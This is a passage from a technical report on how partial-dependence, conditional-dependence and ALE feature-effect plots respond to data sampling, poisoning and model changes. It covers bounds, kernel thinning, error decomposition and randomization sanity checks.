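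$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_s(x_s)-\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}{}'_s(x_s)\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|f(x_s,x_{\bar s}^{(i)})-f(x_s,x_{\bar s}'^{(i)})\big|\le L\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\lVert x_{\bar s}^{(i)}-x_{\bar s}'^{(i)}\big\rVert.$$

If $L=2$ and the rows move by 0.01 on average, the curve can move by at most 0.02. But if every value has changed, the distance between the two lists is 1, and Theorem 2 gives no useful limit on the curve's movement. The smallest average movement over all ways of pairing the rows is called the Wasserstein distance. Using it requires knowing $L$, which is hard to compute for a deep network.

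### Choosing a better sample

A dataset can misrepresent a population without any tampering. A PD curve from 100 random rows differs from the curve for the 10,000 rows they came from, and sampling is mathematically a data perturbation like any other. In "compress then explain", a follow-up, the same four authors try to make that perturbation small by choosing the rows carefully. The paper was a spotlight presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, according to MCML (2025), the Munich centre to which Casalicchio and Bischl belong.

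The method relies on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the averages of any one function $h$ under two distributions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\sup_{\lVert h\rVert\le1}\big|\mathbb{E}_p[h(X)]-\mathbb{E}_q[h(X)]\big|.$$

The condition $\lVert h\rVert\le1$ allows only functions that are smooth enough according to a chosen kernel, which is a formula that scores how similar two rows are. Moving a point slightly therefore changes the MMD only slightly. One can also estimate the MMD by comparing pairs of rows, without estimating a density in 20 dimensions.

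Baniecki and colleagues present their theory as an extension of the total variation bounds. If $C$ is the largest possible $|f|$, their result limits the change in a PD value to $C$ times an estimate of the MMD. For the estimate, they smooth each dataset into a density and take the square root of $\int(p-q)^2$. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big(\int f\,(p-q)\,dx\Big)^2\le\int f^2\,dx\cdot\int(p-q)^2\,dx.$$

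It then replaces $\int f^2\,dx$ with $C^2$. That step is valid only if the region of integration has a volume of at most 1. For a region of volume $V$, the integral can be as large as $C^2V$, so the constant in the bound should be $C\sqrt V$.

The following counterexample is this report's own. Let one feature run from 0 to 100, and let $f$ be 1 on the lower half and −1 on the upper half. If $p$ is uniform on the lower half and $q$ is uniform on the upper half, the averages of $f$ under $p$ and $q$ differ by 2. But $\int(p-q)^2dx=100\cdot0.02^2=0.04$, so the published bound is only $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$. The corrected bound is $\sqrt{100}\cdot0.2=2$, which equals the actual difference. With ten features that each run from −3 to 3, $\sqrt V$ is $6^5=7{,}776$, which makes the corrected bound practically worthless.

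The experiments don't depend on the constant. A procedure called kernel thinning selects about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ rows so that the MMD between the selection and the full dataset is small. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 takes less than a second. Baniecki and colleagues compared the error of plots from the selected rows with that of plots from a random sample of the same size, measuring both against plots from all the rows.

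The experiments on feature effects used boosted-tree models on 30 datasets and repeated the sampling 33 times. Kernel thinning reduced the error on every dataset compared with random sampling. For data on the stability of an electricity grid, the mean absolute error fell from 0.0032 to 0.0007. For a PD plot of Miami house prices, it fell from $49,766 with a random sample of a few dozen houses to $14,031 with kernel thinning.

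Their headline figure is that compression often achieves the same error as random sampling with two to three times fewer model evaluations. This figure pools feature effects with other explanation methods, such as scores for single predictions. The feature-effect tests also covered only PD, in one and two dimensions, although the paper lists ALE among the methods its theory covers. ALE doesn't fit the theory easily, because it divides by the number of rows in each bin, so the quantity it averages itself changes with the data. (The paper doesn't discuss this.)

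Baniecki and colleagues suggest that compression could also make manipulation harder, since a researcher could no longer keep drawing random samples until the plot looked the way they wanted. Compression offers no protection if someone has already poisoned the full dataset, because a good compressed sample reproduces the poisoned distribution.

### How much error comes from sampling

All the rows of a dataset are still only a sample. In work presented at a conference on explainable AI in July 2026, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared estimated curves with the curves of the true function that generated the data. Bischl and Casalicchio are the other two authors. They split the expected squared error into four parts:

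- Model bias is the average error of models trained on many different samples.
- Model variance is the spread between the curves of those models.
- Estimation bias is the systematic error from computing a curve on a finite dataset.
- Estimation variance is the random error from the particular rows used to compute it.

The variance of a PD estimate is the variance of the prediction across rows, with the plotted feature fixed, divided by $n$. A probability has a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard error of a PD value is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 rows that is 0.016, and two unaltered samples of that size will rarely give values more than 0.05 apart. (This calculation is not in the paper.) An auditor who can draw a fresh sample of 1,000 rows should be able to detect an attack that moves a PD value by 0.1.

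ALE averages within each bin, so its precision depends on the number of rows per bin. With $K$ equally full bins, the main part of its estimation variance is proportional to $K/n$ instead of $1/n$. For both ALE and centred PD, this variance vanishes if the plotted feature has no interactions in the model. The same condition protects the shape of a PD curve from poisoned data.

Heiß and colleagues tested the theory on three artificial functions, with samples of 1,250 and 10,000 rows. They fitted boosted trees and generalized additive models (sums of smooth curves, here with pairwise interactions), each in a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. They computed the curves on the training data, on a held-out fifth of the data, and by five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, and averages the curves computed on the remaining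 fifths. They repeated every combination 30 times and averaged the errors over a grid of 100 points.

The table gives their variances for boosted trees with 1,250 rows. The feature is $x_1$, which appears in the term $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$ of a standard test function. Some entries come from subtracting one part from the total.

| Model | Data for the plot | PD, model variance | PD, estimation variance | ALE, model variance | ALE, estimation variance |
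|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Training | 0.0209 | 0.0008 | 0.0229 | 0.0108 |
| Tuned | Held-out | 0.0241 | 0.0039 | 0.0200 | 0.0737 |
| Tuned | Cross-validation | 0.0182 | 0.0008 | 0.0147 | 0.0152 |
| Overfitted | Training | 0.0833 | 0.0029 | 0.4286 | 0.5962 |
| Overfitted | Held-out | 0.0974 | 0.0146 | 1.5201 | 3.1399 |
| Overfitted | Cross-validation | 0.0432 | 0.0028 | 0.0846 | 0.5727 |

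On held-out data, the estimation variance of ALE is 19 times that of PD for the tuned model and more than 200 times for the overfitted one. The held-out set has only 250 rows, or about 2.5 per bin. For the overfitted model, the typical sampling error is $\sqrt{3.14}\approx1.8$ for ALE, whose true curve spans about 7 units, and 0.12 for PD. The exact ALE figures need some caution, because in a few other cases the estimate of this variance exceeded the total variance, which is impossible. Heiß and colleagues attribute this to unstable bin assignments.

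These results bear on whether to compute the plots on training data or held-out data. In the simulations, using the training data added no noticeable bias, even though held-out data is cleaner in theory because the model has not been fitted to it. The training data also had more rows, which reduced the variance. Heiß and colleagues therefore consider training data safe and often preferable, and recommend cross-validation for models that may overfit. They tested only two types of model and functions with few features. They leave for future work the case where the data used for the plot come from a different distribution than the training data, as poisoned data do.

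When features are correlated, PD can have larger errors than ALE, even though ALE is sensitive to sample size. In one of the three functions, $x_1+x_2^2/2+x_1x_2$, the two features have a correlation of 0.9. For tuned boosted trees with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error for $x_1$ on held-out data was 0.301 for PD and 0.047 for ALE, each measured against its own true curve. With 10,000 rows, ALE's error fell to 0.005, but PD's fell only to 0.180. Nearly all of the PD error was bias, as one would expect when trees are evaluated at combinations of feature values that the data hardly contain. The tuned additive model, which can represent this function well, had a PD error of only 0.009 with 1,250 rows.

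## How far a plot can move when the model changes

In the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, the curves varied partly because each new sample produced a different model. Models in use also change, for instance when someone retrains or fine-tunes them, or compresses them to run on cheaper hardware. For these model perturbations, Baniecki and colleagues give one limit on how far PD and CD plots can move and another for ALE plots.

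### The largest gap between two models

Write $f$ for the old model and $f'$ for the new one. Lemma 2 in the paper reads

$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;f)-\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;f')\big|\le\|f-f'\|_\infty=\sup_{x\in\mathbb{R}^p}|f(x)-f'(x)|,$$

$$\big|\mathrm{CD}_s(x_s;f)-\mathrm{CD}_s(x_s;f')\big|\le\|f-f'\|_{\infty,\mathcal X}=\sup_{x\in\mathcal X}|f(x)-f'(x)|.$$

PD can move by at most the largest gap between the two models' predictions anywhere in the input space. For CD, the limit is the largest gap on $\mathcal X$, the set of inputs that can really occur.

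The lemma, which comes from Lin and colleagues, holds because the old and new curves average over the same rows. The difference between them is therefore the average of $f-f'$ over those rows, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If the new model is the old one plus a constant, the curve moves by exactly that constant, so no smaller limit holds for every pair of models.

If compressing a network changes no prediction by more than 0.01, no PD or CD value changes by more than 0.01. If someone retrains a model and recomputes the plot on new data, the limits for the two changes add. For PD, the combined limit is $\|f-f'\|_\infty+2B\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. The paper does not state this sum, but it follows from changing the model first and the data second.

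### Where no real data lie

Comparing two models on a test set shows how much they differ on realistic inputs. That helps with CD, but PD also evaluates the models on combinations of values that never occur together. A more general lemma by Lin and colleagues shows how much this matters. Suppose the models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on realistic inputs, and a share $Q$ of the rows that PD builds at $x_s$ are realistic. Then

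$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;f)-\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;f')\big|\le\varepsilon\,Q+2B\,(1-Q).$$

For models that output probabilities, $2B$ can be replaced with 1, because two probabilities differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $Q=0.6$, the limit is $0.006+0.4=0.406$. (The replacement and the numbers are this report's own.) Two models that are almost indistinguishable on a test set may therefore have very different PD curves. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) confirmed on real data that a modified model can hide discrimination from a PD plot while keeping almost all of its original predictions.

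CD avoids this exposure, but it cannot distinguish models that make the same predictions on the data. In an example that is not from either paper, suppose $x_2=x_1$ in every row, and the two models are $f=x_1$ and $f'=x_2$. Their predictions are identical on all the data, so their CD curves for $x_1$ are too. The PD curve for $x_1$ has slope 1 for $f$ and is flat for $f'$, so PD shows which model uses $x_1$. This matters if the model is not supposed to use that feature. Lin and colleagues think it "perhaps reasonable" that models with equal predictions on all realistic inputs should get equal explanations. That suits someone who cares only about predictions for real cases, but not an auditor who needs to know which column the model uses.

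Lin and colleagues also built logistic regression models that differed little on artificial data. They found that explanations based on conditional averages were more robust than those based on marginal ones. This is the reverse of the result for altered data, where PD was more robust than CD on average.

### A limit for ALE

ALE depends on slopes, so its limit depends on how much the slopes of the two models differ. Let $h=\partial f/\partial x_s$ and $h'=\partial f'/\partial x_s$. Theorem 5 states that

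$$\big|\mathrm{ALE}_s(x_s;f)-\mathrm{ALE}_s(x_s;f')\big|\le(x_s-x_{\min,s})\cdot\|h-h'\|_{\infty,\mathcal X}.$$

To prove it, subtract the two curves. The data have not changed, so both integrals use the same conditional density, and the difference is

$$\int_{x_{\min,s}}^{x_s}\int\big[h(z,x_{\bar s})-h'(z,x_{\bar s})\big]\,p(x_{\bar s}\mid z)\,dx_{\bar s}\,dz.$$

The bound comes from taking absolute values inside the integrals and replacing the gap between the slopes with its largest value. The density integrates to 1, and the outer integral contributes the distance along the feature.

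Baniecki and colleagues also derive a looser bound by replacing the gap between the slopes with $L+L'$, the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. This bound holds because neither slope can exceed its own model's constant, but it doesn't shrink as the models become more alike. For two identical models, it still allows a movement of $2L$ times the distance, while Theorem 5 correctly gives zero.

The supremum in Theorem 5 covers only realistic inputs, as for CD, but ALE can still depend on predictions for unrealistic ones. In the example with $f=x_1$ and $f'=x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is 1 for $f$ and 0 for $f'$ at every data point, so the ALE curves differ as much as the PD curves do. Each slope depends on what the model would predict if one feature changed and the other stayed fixed, and the dataset contains no such rows.

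### A small ripple

Even if two models make nearly the same predictions everywhere, their slopes can be far apart. The following example is this text's own. Take any model $f$ with two features that are nearly identical in the data, differing by far less than 0.01, and add a ripple:

$$f'(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,x_2)+0.01\sin\big(100(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

The sine lies between −1 and 1, so no prediction changes by more than 0.01, on the data or off it. By Lemma 2, neither does any PD value. But the ripple changes the slope in $x_1$ by

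$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_1}\,0.01\sin\big(100(x_1-x_2)\big)=\cos\big(100(x_1-x_2)\big),$$

which is close to 1 wherever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, and so in every row. ALE adds up this extra slope and rises by about 1 over a unit interval, a hundred times the largest change in any prediction. If the old ALE curve fell by 0.5 over the interval, the new one rises by 0.5. Centring doesn't remove the change, because the ripple alters the curve's slope. Theorem 5 allows a movement of exactly 1 here, so the example nearly reaches the limit.

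The effect also depends on how ALE is computed. In the usual estimator, the predictions at the two edges of a bin each change by at most 0.01, so each bin can add at most 0.02 to the movement of the curve. If $x_1$ is spread evenly over the unit interval, the curve moves by 0.92 with 100 bins, 0.71 with 50 and 0.06 with 20, because wide bins miss the ripple between their edges. An estimator that uses the model's gradients, as some do for neural networks, captures the full movement however wide the bins are.

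Training is unlikely to produce a ripple with exactly this shape. A more common risk is that a retrained model shifts its reliance from one of two near-duplicate features to the other. Both versions fit the training data almost equally well, but their PD and ALE plots differ.

### The randomization test

Baniecki and colleagues deliberately damaged trained networks rather than testing small changes like these. They used a test that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had proposed for explanations of image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues argued that a map useful for finding a network's faults should depend on the network's weights, because the weights hold what it has learned. In their model parameter randomization test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones and compared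 the maps before and after. They randomized the whole network at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from layer to layer.

The 2024 experiment adapts the cumulative version. It uses pretrained three-layer networks from OpenXAI for six datasets: HELOC, Pima and the synthetic data from the earlier experiment, plus Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), Credit (good or bad credit score) and Heart (ten-year risk of heart disease). Baniecki and colleagues left out a seventh dataset, COMPAS, because its network did no better than logistic regression. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the weights instead of replacing them, starting with the output layer, then the middle layer, then the first. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the changes in the PD, CD and ALE curves over all features with more than two distinct values. They computed ALE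 from gradients.

All three kinds of curve changed, but in many cases ALE changed significantly less than PD and CD. Baniecki and colleagues count this as ALE failing the test. They limit this verdict to "many cases" in the section on the experiment, but not in their conclusion.

An appendix gives the accuracy of the networks after each step. For three of the datasets, with noise of 0.5, it fell as follows:

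| Dataset | Before noise | Output layer | Last two layers | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 74% | 69% | 59% | 50% |
| Synthetic | 92% | 90% | 79% | 52% |
| Pima | 77% | 74% | 63% | 59% |

Even noise of 0.1 in all three layers lowered the accuracy to between 66% and 70%.

These figures matter for the verdict because a plot should stay stable when the model has barely changed, but not when the model no longer works. With noise in the output layer, the synthetic network keeps 90% accuracy, nearly as high as before, so a curve that hardly moves may still describe it correctly. With noise in all three layers, the network performs little better than chance on that dataset. If its curves still look like the old ones, a reader can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

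ALE can have both faults, too much movement in one situation and too little in another. The ripple changes predictions very little but changes slopes a lot, in a pattern chosen to line up with the data. Random noise in the weights may change predictions a lot without moving the average slopes much. Theorem 5 doesn't rule this out, since it sets a maximum for the movement and no minimum. No minimum exists for PD either. If two independent features have mean zero, adding $x_1x_2$ to a model can change its predictions greatly without moving the PD, CD or ALE curve of either feature. (This example is not in the paper.)

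### Level, shape and the verdict on ALE

The comparison between ALE and the other two plots may depend partly on how the curves were positioned vertically. The experiment measures the absolute difference in height between the old and new curves, summed over features and points. If noise raises every prediction by 0.3, the PD and CD curves rise by 0.3, but an uncentred ALE curve doesn't move. Baniecki and colleagues do not specify whether they centred the ALE curves. Rerunning their public code with and without centring would show whether it affects the comparison.

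A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the issue could be large. Suppose the last hidden layer has 16 neurons with ReLU activations, each with a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 across rows. Adding noise of 0.5 to the output weights shifts the mean output, before its conversion to a probability, by about $0.5\cdot\sqrt{16}\cdot1=2$. The part of the change that varies between rows is only about $0.5\cdot\sqrt{16}\cdot0.25=0.5$. Much of the noise acts like a constant because activations after a ReLU are never negative. The conversion to a probability turns some of this shift into a change of slope, but the shift would still move PD and CD far more than an uncentred ALE curve.

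Measuring changes in height can reverse a reader's ranking of which plot is more sensitive. For example, if noise turns an ALE curve that rose by 0.1 into one that falls by 0.1, and lifts a PD curve by 0.3 without changing its shape, the average distance is about 0.1 for ALE and 0.3 for PD. ALE is less sensitive by this measure, although only the ALE curve shows a different trend.

Baniecki and colleagues note that their result agrees with an earlier test by Lin and colleagues on explanations of single predictions. On a wine-quality dataset, two gradient-based methods kept more of their original pattern under randomization than methods that average over removed features. Lin and colleagues measured similarity by correlation, which ignores vertical shifts, so centring cannot explain their finding. The finding partly supports the idea that gradient-based explanations respond less to damaged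 weights, but it concerns importance scores rather than curves. One could test the same idea for ALE by centring all three kinds of curve and comparing their shapes.

### The dispute over randomization tests

Baniecki and colleagues describe earlier work as showing that randomization does not significantly affect gradient-based explanations, but the original findings were more mixed. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), plain gradients changed greatly as a network's layers were randomized, while the maps from guided backpropagation, which modifies how gradients are passed back through the network, stayed similar. Gradient-based ALE averages plain gradients, so these findings give no particular reason to expect it to fail the same test.

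Later, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also questioned what failing the test means. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the outcome depends on the task and that the test is no reason to prefer either method.

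In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that guided backpropagation did poorly in the randomization test but outperformed several gradient methods when they blurred the regions a map marked as important and measured how far the prediction dropped. They found two causes for this discrepancy. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score in the randomization test because two random maps have nothing in common, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. Second, randomizing from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the randomized network won't either, so a faithful map should still leave it blank.

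Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its predictions and therefore its explanations. They object to ranking methods by the amount of change, and recommend the test only for checking whether randomizing the parameters has any effect. The textbook similarly defends the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

ALE doesn't clearly fail by that standard, because the 2024 verdict is based on ALE changing less than PD and CD, not on ALE staying the same. The objection about early layers is strongest for the first two steps, when the first layer is still intact. It is weaker once noise has reached all three layers, and an ALE curve that kept its shape then would be cause for concern. The objection about noisy maps matters less here because each curve averages over many rows, but a vertical shift can inflate the scores of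 PD and CD much as noise inflates the score of a saliency map.

### Curves from equally good models

Choosing between several models that predict about equally well is more common than adding noise to a working model. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, propose plotting PD for all of them. They trained up to about 20 models on each of 35 regression datasets, kept those whose error was within 5% of the best, and averaged their PD curves. They drew a confidence band around the average by resampling the models. On 15 of the 29 datasets where more than one model qualified, the band contained less than 70% of the best model's curve.

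The band covers less of the best model's curve when a larger share of the models qualifies (rank correlation −0.53). Cavus and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity among the models. Part of it may come from the method, because a band around an average narrows as more models are included, even if their curves are as far apart as before. With only two or three models, a 95% band should span all of their curves, and coverage was at least 96% on all eight datasets with that few models.

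In an applied study, *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by showing the spread of the curves themselves. They trained 100 random forests on resampled versions of a survey of 34,646 people in Brazil and plotted the band that held the middle 95% of the PD curves. Predicted anxiety risk declined from about age 50, and the bands widened at older ages, where there were probably fewer respondents. They set no accuracy threshold and used only one type of model, so the bands show how far retraining moves a random forest's curve, but not how far the curve would move with another type of model, such as a neural network.
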